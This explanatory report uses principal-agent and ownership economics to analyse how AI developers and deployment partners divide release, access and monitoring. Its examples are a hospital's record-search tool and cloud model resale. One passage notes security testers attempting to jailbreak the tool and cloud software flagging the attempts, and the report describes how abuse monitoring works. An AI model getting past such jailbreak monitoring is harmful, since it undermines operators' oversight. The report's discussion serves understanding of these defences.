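# Conflicts between AI developers and their deployment partners over release, access and monitoring

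## Who builds, who deploys and who monitors

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model trains it and controls its design, but often an outside organisation, called a co-deployer, puts it into use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others train the most capable models, which cloud companies, software firms, banks, hospitals and government departments build into services. Developers and co-deployers have to agree on when a model goes into service, who may use it and for what, and who monitors the results. They often disagree, partly because they want different things from the technology and partly because neither can see everything the other does.

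### One model in one hospital system

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, runs a tool called Scout inside its electronic patient records. A doctor types a question about a patient, and Scout searches that patient's notes, test results and imaging reports and returns an answer that cites them. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 such tasks (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). OpenAI trained the GPT models that Scout uses. Microsoft runs them on Azure, its cloud service, and charges by use. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, an in-house team, built Scout on top of them and operates it. Microsoft and Duke are co-deployers, and Microsoft is Duke's supplier.

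Deployment is the decision about whether, when and in what version to put a system into service. OpenAI made that decision when it released the models, and Microsoft made it again when it added them to its catalogue. Duke then spent ten months on its own decision. It ran a randomised trial in seven specialties from September to December 2025, alongside a limited launch that began with 213 people who already knew the team. A security review followed, and by 27 April 2026 the hospital's security office, compliance office and committee on clinical algorithms had all signed off. Scout opened across the hospital system on 9 July.

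Access decisions determine who may use a system and for what purposes. Duke made 8,306 accounts eligible, for doctors, physician assistants, nurse practitioners and some others, and required users to finish a course of about eleven minutes before they could use Scout. It left registered nurses out of the July expansion, although some had used Scout in the earlier phases. Duke also limited Scout's purpose, which excludes diagnosing or recommending treatment. Duke must itself follow Microsoft's product terms and code of conduct, so it cannot allow its staff to do anything Microsoft forbids.

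Monitoring covers who can see the record of use and who can act on it, up to suspending a customer. Duke logs every task with its answer, citations and cost. According to Microsoft's data privacy documentation, automated systems screen prompts and outputs for abuse, and authorised Microsoft employees may read samples that the systems flag. A customer with sensitive material can apply to have storage and human review turned off, but automated checks may continue, and Microsoft can still slow or suspend the account if they point to serious abuse. On its abuse monitoring page, Microsoft promises to email most customers and give them a chance to explain before it cuts them off. OpenAI sees none of this traffic, because Microsoft does not share prompts or outputs with the developers whose models it sells in this way.

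A monitor's position affects which problems it can catch. When Duke's security testers tried to jailbreak Scout by writing prompts meant to get the model past its limits, Microsoft's security software detected the attempts and raised alerts. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. A filter for harmful content would not be expected to flag a wrong sum, and the output looked plausible, so only people who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke caught it before any affected summary entered a patient's chart, and changed Scout's instructions so that Scout copies medication details word for word and doesn't calculate doses.

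Microsoft's cloud also offers Claude, Anthropic's family of models, but the companies divide responsibilities differently there. According to Microsoft's announcement, Anthropic runs the models and processes customer data, while Microsoft handles sign-in, access controls and billing. InfoQ (2026) reported that Claude's automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's reviewers, so customer data can leave Azure. It also quoted a consultant on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred the use of Claude through Azure over data handling. That is one anonymous post, but a similar dispute arose between the two companies in June 2026. Anthropic had decided to keep all prompts and outputs from its new Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days on every platform, and for up to two years when its classifiers flagged a breach of its usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may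 do with a model. Microsoft balked, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

### Agency costs in both directions

Economists have a name for reliance of this sort. In a principal-agent problem one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, whose aims differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully see. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and hands over some authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal would have chosen, and keeping the two in line costs money. Jensen and Meckling split that cost into three parts:

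agency costs = monitoring by the principal + bonding by the agent + residual loss

Monitoring in their sense includes budget limits, pay and operating rules as well as observation, so it covers usage policies and safeguards, the technical limits that a developer builds into or around a model. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee its good conduct, or to promise compensation if it fails. The Scout team incurred a bonding cost when it rerouted its logs so that others could verify them independently. Residual loss is the harm that the agent's departures from the principal's interests still cause after both sides have spent what is worth spending on monitoring and bonding.

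Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a cloud company screens its customers carelessly and the resulting misuse would cost the developer 10 in lost reputation. Audits costing 3 cut that loss to 4. If the cloud company also pays 1 for an outside certificate, the loss falls to 2, for a total of 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. Close surveillance of every customer might raise monitoring costs to 8 and eliminate the loss, for a total of 9 with the certificate. The two companies do best at 6, with some misuse remaining. If that remaining misuse also costs strangers 20, the true totals are 26 and 9, but the companies still choose the first option because they don't count the strangers' loss.

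Jensen and Meckling wrote about shareholders and managers, where it is fairly clear who works for whom. Their definition of agency fits a cloud company that resells a model only loosely, because the company does not simply work for the developer. But they noted that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, even one with no clear principal, such as co-authoring their paper. Developers and co-deployers cooperate in this way, and each is the principal in some respects and the agent in others.

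A developer relies on its co-deployer to keep safeguards on, enforce the usage policy against paying customers and report problems. Much of this is hidden action, meaning conduct that the other party cannot observe. If someone at Duke asked Scout for something that OpenAI prohibits, OpenAI would have to rely on Microsoft or Duke to notice.

A co-deployer relies on the developer's account of what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what changed in the latest version. It also needs continued access to the model. In summer 2026 Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models and switched them off for everyone because it could not apply a narrower block quickly enough. Jan Karstens of the software firm Avantra said in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that companies that had planned for the loss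 of any one supplier barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. ITPro also cited a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, according to which 47% of enterprises would stop working properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day.

Knowledge is divided along the same lines. Users know best how they will use a system, and therefore how its failure would harm them, but they may not know about limitations found further up the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture. General-purpose models make this worse. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts them with task-specific systems, whose builders often worked alongside the buyer, and both could foresee most of the ways the system might do harm. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot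 foresee every use, such as each hospital that will ask it about doses.

The European Union's AI Act tries to assign duties along the chain by distinguishing the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. A deployer who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose legally becomes a provider. Duties can still fall on the wrong party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to evidence that software providers have at times pushed risk management onto end-users who had no practical control over the risk. It also argues that some protections, such as keeping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better when built into the model than when every downstream firm adds its own overlapping fix. This is a practical reason to have the developer set certain limits, whatever its motives.

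### The people outside the contract

Scout's tasks drew on 37,002 patient records. The clinicians who used it accepted an agreement about logging, but the patients signed neither OpenAI's contract with Microsoft nor Microsoft's with Duke, and a wrong dose would harm them first. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals fit those of society and take account of everyone it affects. The difference is externalities, effects on people who neither agreed to them nor receive compensation. In one of the paper's examples, a man builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system is directly aligned because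 it does what he wants, but it is not socially aligned.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and mention in a footnote that different entities could do these things, which would complicate matters. In a partnership, different entities usually do. A model that refuses a hospital's request because its developer trained it to is directly aligned with the developer and misaligned with the hospital, but the refusal could be good or bad for patients.

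People may agree that outcome A is better than B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a socially aligned system respect this partial ordering by never choosing B or C when A is available. The ordering does not settle the choice between B and C, and many disputes between developers and their partners are over choices of that kind. Rules built into a system can restrain a careless or unscrupulous operator, which is an argument for a developer's safeguards. But Korinek and Balwit also warn that a well-meaning party who misreads society's preferences becomes a dictator, particularly where no democratic process can correct the mistake. A developer that sets one rule for every hospital, bank and ministry runs that risk, while a deployer that wants no rules risks harming strangers.

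### Why every partner has mixed aims

Disputes over deployment, access and monitoring repeatedly involve three aims: social benefit, profit, and control of the technology. The first two do not divide neatly between developer and partner. Anthropic professes a social mission, but it also has large computing costs, which only heavy sales or outside investors can cover. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing and made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal business. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will not slow its work unless the whole industry does, and its founders will continue to largely run it through a special share.

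Commercial partners also have competing interests. Microsoft earns money from each prompt but owes its customers confidentiality, and it says some of them have no right to let it store and read their data. Duke's managers wanted better care and lower costs. They removed a shortcut that searched a patient's entire history, because summarizing a full history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window, but they still let clinicians enter the longer dates by hand.

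So a party's position is weak evidence of its motive. A developer that demands logs may want to catch misuse, but it also gains information about customers its partner considers its own. A cloud company that refuses may be protecting a bank's files, but it also keeps a competitor away from that customer. Anthropic, for its part, cautions in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

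### Four forms of partnership

The simplest arrangement is a licence. The developer lets another company use its model inside that company's product, usually for a fee that rises with use, and the contract and the developer's policies govern how the model is used. For example, Snap built its "My AI" chatbot on OpenAI's models, according to a January 2025 staff report on AI partnerships by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The developer's main leverage over the licensee is the threat to end the deal or cut off the service.

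Selling models through a cloud company puts that company between the developer and the user. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer a catalogue of models, and a business such as the delivery company DoorDash picks one and builds on it. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The developer reaches customers it could not easily reach alone but, as the Azure examples show, does not always see what they do.

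An investment with governance rights gives the partner a stake in the developer itself. The FTC found that the cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic gave them equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. At least one deal let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. A large investment does not always come with voting rights. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9%, but press reports that the FTC cited described its shares as non-voting. The outcome of a dispute often depends on who holds residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Two companies can also have several of these relationships at once. Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud providers as "investors,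 customers, distribution partners and competitors", and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon on computing, whether or not it uses the capacity.

In a joint venture, two or more independent parties own and govern a business together, usually through a separate company with its own board. The partners can cover release, access and monitoring in its founding agreement and make some of these decisions reserved matters, which the company may not decide without a named partner's consent. For instance, a developer could hold a veto over releasing a new version while its partner chose the customers. If two partners can each block a decision and cannot agree, the company is deadlocked, and a model may stay off the market, or stay on it, because nobody has the power to change that.

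## Economic models of hidden conduct and revenue sharing

A developer can hold a veto over release and still not know whether its partner ran the tests it promised. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in the context of managers, insurers and salespeople, and some have modelled it for AI since 2023. Their models show how a revenue-sharing contract can push one partner towards a release the other would refuse, and how much checking it takes to prevent that.

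### A release before testing

Suppose a developer and a co-deployer split the revenue from a new model equally, and the co-deployer controls the release. If it releases the model immediately, the model earns 10 and causes expected harm of 12 to outsiders. If it tests first, the model earns 7, because rivals take some customers, and causes expected harm of 2. Counting the harm to outsiders, testing is better, with a net value of 5 (7 − 2) compared with −2 (10 − 12) for immediate release.

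Each partner gives outside harm only some weight w, out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. Its payoff is half the revenue minus w times the harm:

early release: 5 − 12w

release after testing: 3.5 − 2w

Early release gives the higher payoff when 10w < 1.5, or w < 0.15. A co-deployer that puts a weight of w = 0.1 on the harm gets 3.8 from early release and 3.3 from testing, so it gains 0.5 by skipping the tests. A developer with w = 0.5 gets −1 from early release and 2.5 from testing, so it prefers to wait.

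If the developer could see whether the tests took place, the partners could settle their conflict with a payment. Waiting is worth 3.5 to the developer and costs the co-deployer 0.5, so both would be better off if the developer paid the co-deployer 1 to run the tests. But if the co-deployer can cut the tests short and report that it finished them, it would take the payment and still release early.

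The contract could instead impose a penalty P, which the co-deployer pays if the developer catches it skipping the tests, with probability p. The penalty deters skipping only if pP exceeds 0.5. If the contract caps P at the co-deployer's revenue of 5, p must exceed 10%. A co-deployer that gives outside harm no weight gains 1.5 by skipping the tests, so p must exceed 30%. If audits wrongly blame an honest co-deployer 4% of the time, the 10% threshold rises to 14%, because an honest co-deployer also faces an expected fine.

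### What a noisy signal is worth

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave hidden action its standard mathematical form. An agent chooses an action a that the principal cannot see. The action and luck together produce an outcome x, such as profit, and the principal pays the agent s(x). She chooses the payment rule to solve:

maximise E[G(x − s(x))]

subject to E[U(s(x))] − V(a) ≥ H, where a is the action that maximises E[U(s(x))] − V(a)

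Here E means the expected value, G and U are the two parties' utilities from money, V(a) is the agent's disutility of effort, and H is what he could get elsewhere. The agent will sign only if he expects at least H, and he then chooses the effort that is best for him.

If the principal could see the agent's action, she could pay for the right one and punish any other. When she can't, his pay has to depend on the outcome, so a risk-averse agent bears risk he doesn't control. Holmstrom proved that, under fairly general conditions, the resulting contract is strictly worse than the one with visible effort. In his example of a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine keeps running, the repairman puts in half as much effort when it can't be observed.

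The best payment rule bases pay on how strongly the outcome suggests that the agent shirked. A cloud company should therefore lose little over misuse that no screening could have stopped, and much more over misuse that ordinary screening nearly always catches.

Holmstrom's main result is that any extra signal about the action, however noisy, can make both parties better off, provided it gives information that the outcome does not and costs nothing to collect. To save money, the principal can investigate only after a bad outcome, or at random. Microsoft's human review of flagged prompts is much like investigating after a bad outcome. In a footnote, Holmstrom adds that if a check reveals the action exactly and the contract allows heavy penalties, arbitrarily rare checks are enough. The cap on P rules this out in the early-release example. The cost condition matters too, because a bank that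 wants its prompts kept private loses some privacy with every signal that a developer collects from them.

### Revenue is easy to measure and safety is not

Most agents have more than one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measured.

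The same problem arises if a co-deployer divides its effort between raising revenue (t₁) and safety (t₂), at a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The principal gains B(t₁, t₂) but can measure only revenue, with a random error of variance σ². She pays a fixed fee plus k for each unit of measured revenue. The fee only moves money between the two, so the best contract maximises their joint surplus:

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rk²σ²

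The last term is the cost of exposing the agent to random swings in pay, and r is his aversion to risk. The agent chooses his effort in response to k. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best rate is

k = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on revenue and on safety. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much harder each task gets as the agent does more of the other.

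When revenue is measured without error, the denominator is 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5 and extra effort is worth 1 on either task, k is 0.5. If extra safety effort is worth 2 instead, k falls to zero, and the principal should not tie pay to revenue, even though she measures it perfectly. The formula applies only if the agent would do some safety work without being paid for it. If the unmeasured work is essential and the agent doesn't mind a moderate amount of work, a fixed fee beats any share of measured output, even for an agent indifferent to risk, because any positive k would draw all his effort to the measured task.

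A licence fee that rises with use gives both partners an incentive to increase usage. The fee does not reward a filter that blocks misuse, and the filter may reduce sales. But principal-agent theory only partly fits AI partnerships, because it treats the value of safety as the principal's own. Harm to third parties counts only as far as the principal cares about it, so two partners who care little about that harm would agree to strong incentives for usage.

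Changing who owns the asset is one remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that a principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive, and that restrictions matter most where performance is hardest to measure. For example, a usage policy that bans a whole category of customers removes the co-deployer's temptation to sell to them, so nobody has to measure how carefully it screens them. They also find that a principal does best to give the easily measured tasks to one agent and the hard-to-measure ones to another, which favours giving safety tests to people whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

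### When closer monitoring backfires

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) showed how more information can hurt the principal, unlike in the models discussed so far. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who knows little about a proposal usually approves it, so the subordinate has real authority.

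In their model the two look for a project. The principal learns what every project would pay with probability E, at a cost g_P(E), and the agent does so with probability e, at a cost g_A(e). Her favourite project pays her B and the agent βb. His favourite pays him b and her αB. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far their interests agree. When she has formal authority, the payoffs are:

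u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the one he prefers, and she approves it because she can't do better by guessing. The agent therefore searches until (1 − E)b equals the marginal cost of his effort, where E is the probability that she is informed and b is his benefit from his preferred project. He searches less when she is more likely to overrule him, because his search is then worth less to him.

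If B = 10, α = 0.8, b = 0.8 and the effort cost is e²/2, the agent chooses e = 0.8(1 − E). A principal who never investigates gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4, while one who is informed 20% of the time gets only about 6.1, because e drops from 0.8 to 0.64. Even if investigating costs her nothing, she has to be informed more than about 44% of the time to do better than if she never investigated.

Duke's team, for example, could correct Scout's dose errors itself. The team would have had less reason to look for those errors if OpenAI or Microsoft had been likely to overrule its choices about the product.

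Aghion and Tirole exclude from their claim any conduct that both sides know in advance to be wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where closer checks make the agent behave better. Skipping a test that the contract requires is conduct of this kind, so more detection helps in the early-release example. Choosing which uses of a model are worth developing takes initiative, so close supervision may do harm there. Experimenters have tested how much people cut their effort under supervision.

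When a co-deployer hands over its logs to prove it ran its tests, it also lets the developer second-guess its products. An auditor who read the logs only for listed breaches, and told the developer nothing else, would keep most of the deterrent without reducing the co-deployer's initiative.

Formal authority also affects what the agent reports. In the model, when a subordinate has information that would help the principal investigate, he shares it only if β is greater than e, that is, if he expects to do better from her informed choice than from getting his own way. If a developer tends to cut off service in response to bad news, its partner has a reason not to report incidents. A partner that holds formal authority can share information without fear of being overruled, although it may not bother if sharing takes effort.

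Formal authority also gives less control when products become obsolete quickly. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a substitute will make a product obsolete, the less time the principal spends investigating and the more likely she is to approve whatever the agent proposes. Successors often replace leading AI models within months, so a right to approve releases may give a developer little control unless it can review them quickly.

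In one economic model, who should have formal authority depends on what each side loses when the other gets its way, which is B(1 − α) for the principal and b(1 − β) for the agent. The principal should delegate when her loss is small relative to the agent's. By that test, a developer would let a hospital design its own search tool, but would keep the decision on uses that could greatly harm the developer's interests or outsiders it cares about.

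### Bargaining over a model that both sides improve

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, built a model specifically for AI. A generalist, in effect the developer, trains a general-purpose model. A specialist then adapts it to one field, as a co-deployer might. They bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue. The generalist brings the model to performance q₀, and the specialist raises it to q₁. In the basic version revenue equals final performance, each side knows the other's costs, and costs rise with the square of the improvement:

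U_G = δq₁ − c₀q₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)q₁ − c₁(q₁ − q₀)²

Each side invests until a further improvement costs more than its share of the extra revenue. The generalist stops at q₀ = δ/(2c₀), and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

Suppose the generalist's cost parameter, c₀, is 1 and the specialist's, c₁, is 0.5, so the specialist can improve the model more cheaply. A generalist that could dictate the terms would take two-thirds of the revenue, for a payoff of 1/3. If it took all the revenue, the specialist would do no work and the generalist's payoff would fall to 1/4. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside developers sell iPhone apps and takes a share of the revenue.

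When there are many specialists, each falls into one of three types. Contributors invest in the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out. The cost and revenue of a first small improvement usually determine which type a specialist will be. Free-riders add no safeguards of their own, so their customers depend entirely on those the developer built in.

The division of revenue also changes the early-release example. A co-deployer that receives a fraction f of the revenue prefers early release when 3f is greater than 10w. With w = 0.1, it prefers to test once its share falls below a third. The developer now receives more than two-thirds but still prefers to test because its w is 0.5, so no detection is necessary. But a smaller share also reduces the co-deployer's investment in adapting the model, and some of that work, like Duke's on doses, protects people.

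*Fine-Tuning Games* models only performance and includes no harm to people outside the deal. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) extends it by adding safety as an attribute that both sides can improve, along with a regulator that sets minimum safety levels. In the simplest case, all costs and prices equal 1 and safety is the only attribute. Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49.

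Suppose the generalist and the specialist split revenue equally, and a rule requires only the specialist to meet a weak minimum safety standard. Because the specialist must meet it, the generalist stops investing in safety, and its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The specialist makes all the safety investment, and its payoff falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in the deal. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this type backfires whenever both sides receive part of the revenue. The same may be true of private contracts, where a clause that makes only the co-deployer responsible for a modest safety standard could lead the developer to do less.

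Safety minimums for both sides have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each side's payoff rises to 0.25. The partners could not get this result through promises alone, because the specialist moves last and would gain by investing less than it agreed to. A binding rule makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

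In this model customers pay for safety, so revenue rises with it. That may be true for a hospital worried about wrong doses, but not in the early-release example, where the less safe choice earns more and strangers bear the harm. The two-attribute version doesn't cover that example either, because it puts a price on both performance and safety.

### A contract for ethical effort

Yoo and Giannetti (2024), in *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI*, apply the hidden-action model directly to alignment. The principal is the user of a system and the agent is its developer, who chooses high or low ethical effort, e. High effort costs the developer more but makes a large benefit π to the user more likely. The developer's payoff is v(w) − g(e), where w here is its pay and g(e) is the cost of effort.

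When the user can see the developer's effort, a risk-averse developer should get a reward that is fixed for each level of effort and rises with effort. When the user can't see the effort and the developer is indifferent to risk, the contract w(π) = π − A works just as well. The developer receives the whole benefit, π, and pays the user a fixed sum, A, which Yoo and Giannetti call the "alignment price". Because the developer bears the full gain or loss from its choice, it chooses the efficient level of effort.

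The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on π including everything that matters. In practice a contract would use something the parties can measure, such as revenue, which leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose the co-deployer from the early-release example is the agent and receives all the revenue in exchange for a fixed fee. With w defined as in that example and set to 0.1, early release is worth 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 to the co-deployer and testing is worth 7 − 0.2 = 6.8. Its gain from skipping the tests rises from 0.5 to 2. Even if the cap on penalties doubles to 10 along with its revenue, the probability of detection must exceed 20% to deter this.

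The contract also requires an agent that can absorb large losses. Yoo and Giannetti acknowledge that they leave out social pressure and fast-changing technology, and they recommend research on settings with several principals and on incentives that change over time.

### Repeated dealing, reputation and several principals

The seller of an AI service may act in ways that a co-deployer cannot observe. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much computing to spend on a task. If the contract pays the agent a share of the value, it switches models once its share crosses a threshold. In tests on six pairs of open models, using mathematics and general-knowledge questions, simple learning programs playing the two parties settled on terms close to those predicted.

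*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) covers subscriptions and pay-as-you-go access, which have no fixed end date. Its best contracts depend on a running measure of how strongly the evidence favours one account of the provider's conduct over another. This closely resembles Holmstrom's rule for a single outcome.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes existing contract models for AI as one-shot or per-service. Its own model adds length of service and reputation, but the agent in it is an AI system rather than a company.

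Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a relationship closer to a continuing partnership between companies. Their analysis covers two periods, with a rival developer entering in the second. The deployer learns how to adapt the first developer's model through use, which makes switching harder. The first developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, meaning how much technical information and how many tools and rights it provides. Openness helps the deployer in the first period but also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later.

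When the deployer learns little from use, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and let the deployer leave. When learning is stronger, the developer restricts openness to keep the deployer. When learning is very strong, the developer cuts the fee and opens up again, though not fully. None of these choices depends on safety, so a developer that withholds technical information from its partner may simply be protecting its sales.

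Repeated dealing can greatly reduce the need for detection. Suppose the partners in the early-release example expect to release a model every year, and the co-deployer values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. The developer will end the partnership if it catches a skipped test. The co-deployer earns 3.3 a year by testing, so the future partnership is worth 0.9 × 3.3/0.1 = 29.7 to it. A 1.7% chance of detection is then enough to outweigh the gain of 0.5 from skipping the test, without any fine. The threat is believable because the developer gets −1 a year from a partner that keeps releasing early, and would rather have no partner.

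The result depends heavily on the co-deployer's alternatives. If it could move to a rival developer and earn 3 a year, being caught would cost it only 2.7 in total, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 18.5% to deter it. Reputation helps if the rival hears about the skipped test and refuses to deal, but less so when confidentiality clauses keep the reason for a split private. The principal's reputation matters too. Aghion and Tirole sketch how a principal who deals with many agents could become known for intervening only on important matters, which would preserve the agents' initiative while keeping the right to intervene.

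The analysis is more complicated when an agent has several principals, such as the partners in a joint venture, an example Aghion and Tirole mention. If each partner has a veto, conflicting interests make it more likely that one will block the agent's proposal, and each has more reason to investigate for itself. Under looser arrangements, the agent may be able to play the partners off against each other.

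Even without a joint venture, a cloud company such as Microsoft has obligations to several developers and to its customers, and a promise to one party can weaken a promise to another. In the early-release example, if a customer's confidentiality clause cut the developer's chance of detecting a skipped test from 12% to 5%, the expected fine would fall from 0.6 to 0.25, and skipping the test would be profitable again.

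## Economic models of ownership and the final say

In the early-release example, the contract required tests that were difficult to check. Often the contract does not cover the decision at all. A developer and a hospital that sign a contract in January cannot specify what to do about a capability that nobody discovers until June. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what happens in every situation. In situations the contract does not cover, the outcome depends on who holds the residual control rights.

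### Decisions that the contract leaves open

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the usual reasons contracts have gaps. People cannot think of every contingency, drafting and enforcement cost money, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, because they plan to renegotiate when they know more or because one party would reveal what it knows by raising the issue. A developer that expects its next model to be good at writing malware might prefer not to propose a malware clause while it is negotiating the price.

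*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) showed why control over decisions that a contract doesn't cover affects what people do long before any dispute. Suppose a software firm can spend 6 adapting a developer's model to insurance claims, and the adapted product will earn 10. The two can't write the quality of the adaptation into a contract, so they bargain over the 10 after the firm has spent its money. If the developer can cut off access, the firm earns nothing without a deal, and an even split gives it 5, less than it spent. The firm foresees this and doesn't invest, although the project would have made a profit of 4. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

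Now suppose the firm has a licence that the developer cannot withdraw, and could earn 8 without the developer's help. It gets 8 plus half of the remaining 2, or 9, so it invests. But the developer's share falls from 5 to 1, so it has less reason to improve the model for this customer. Since control strengthens the holder's incentive to invest but weakens the other party's, in this theory control should go to the party whose investment matters more.

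Hart and Moore (1990) extended the argument to many people and assets. In their model, a party whom nobody can replace should own the asset, and two parties should not both hold a veto over it, since each would have nothing if talks failed. However, more control does not always bring more effort. *The Role of Decision Rights in Co-development Initiatives* (Agrawal and Oraiopoulos, 2018) models a buyer and a seller who develop a product together. In this model, a seller who can both set the contract terms and later choose among them works less hard than one who can only set the terms.

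In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) apply this reasoning to firms that build specialised AI products. A general-purpose developer can spread the cost of better planning and reasoning over every industry, but audit trails and review procedures for one profession are of little use in another. Nobody has enough reason to invest in them if the specialist firm loses control of them. By that logic, Duke, which found the dose errors, should control Scout's review procedures, even though OpenAI and Microsoft supply the more expensive technology.

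### Savings that the contract does not forbid

In the insurance example, investment is only beneficial. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) adds investment that saves the owner money but lowers quality in ways that no contract specifies. A government can run a service through its own employee or hire a contractor who owns the facility. The contractor can cut costs without the government's approval, but the employee cannot.

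Suppose each unit of effort on cutting costs saves 10 and lowers quality by 6, and e units of effort cost e²/2. The two sides together gain 4 per unit before the cost of effort, so the best effort is 4 units. A contractor who owns the facility keeps the full saving of 10 and puts in 10 units, which leaves the two sides with a joint loss of 10. An employee bargains over the net gain of 4 and gets at most half of it. If he gets half, he puts in 2 units, for a joint gain of 6. If the harm to quality were only 2 per unit, the joint gain would be 30 with the contractor and 24 with the employee.

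Hart, Shleifer and Vishny applied the model to prisons, where a private operator can save on guards' pay and training at the risk of more violence. An AI co-deployer that owns its service could similarly use a cheaper filter instead of people to review flagged conversations, and still comply with its contract.

Shleifer (1998), in *State versus Private Ownership*, prefers private ownership wherever incentives to innovate and contain costs must be strong, and argues that contracts and regulation can deal with many social goals. Contracts work well for response times or uptime, which they can define, but less well for a human reviewer's judgement. A developer therefore has a better claim to control safeguards whose quality is hard to describe than to control the rest of its partner's product.

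### Control for the party that cares more

The contractor in that model doesn't care about quality for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, studied the case where both parties value the good and each benefits from it whether or not it is still involved. They concluded that control should go to the party that values the good more, even if the other party makes all the investment.

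In the first example, only the government can improve a school, at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity. If the government owns the school and has already improved it, the charity knows that the government will keep it running, so the charity pays nothing. The government foresees this and doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school, the improvement is worth nothing until the two agree, because the charity cannot finish the job alone. They split the total value of 6 equally, and the government invests because its share of 3 exceeds the cost of 2.

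The same reasoning applies when both parties invest. Suppose a mission-driven party and a commercial party both work on a model's safety. Each unit of investment produces one unit of safety, which is worth 6 to the mission-driven party and 2 to the commercial party. If talks fail, the party in control continues alone and keeps all the benefit of its own investment but only a quarter of the benefit of the other's.

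Write b for the amount of safety if they cooperate and B for the amount if talks fail. Cooperation is worth 8b to the pair and failure 8B. Each party gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half the gain from agreeing:

mission party: 6B + ½(8b − 8B) = 4b + 2B

commercial party: 2B + ½(8b − 8B) = 4b − 2B

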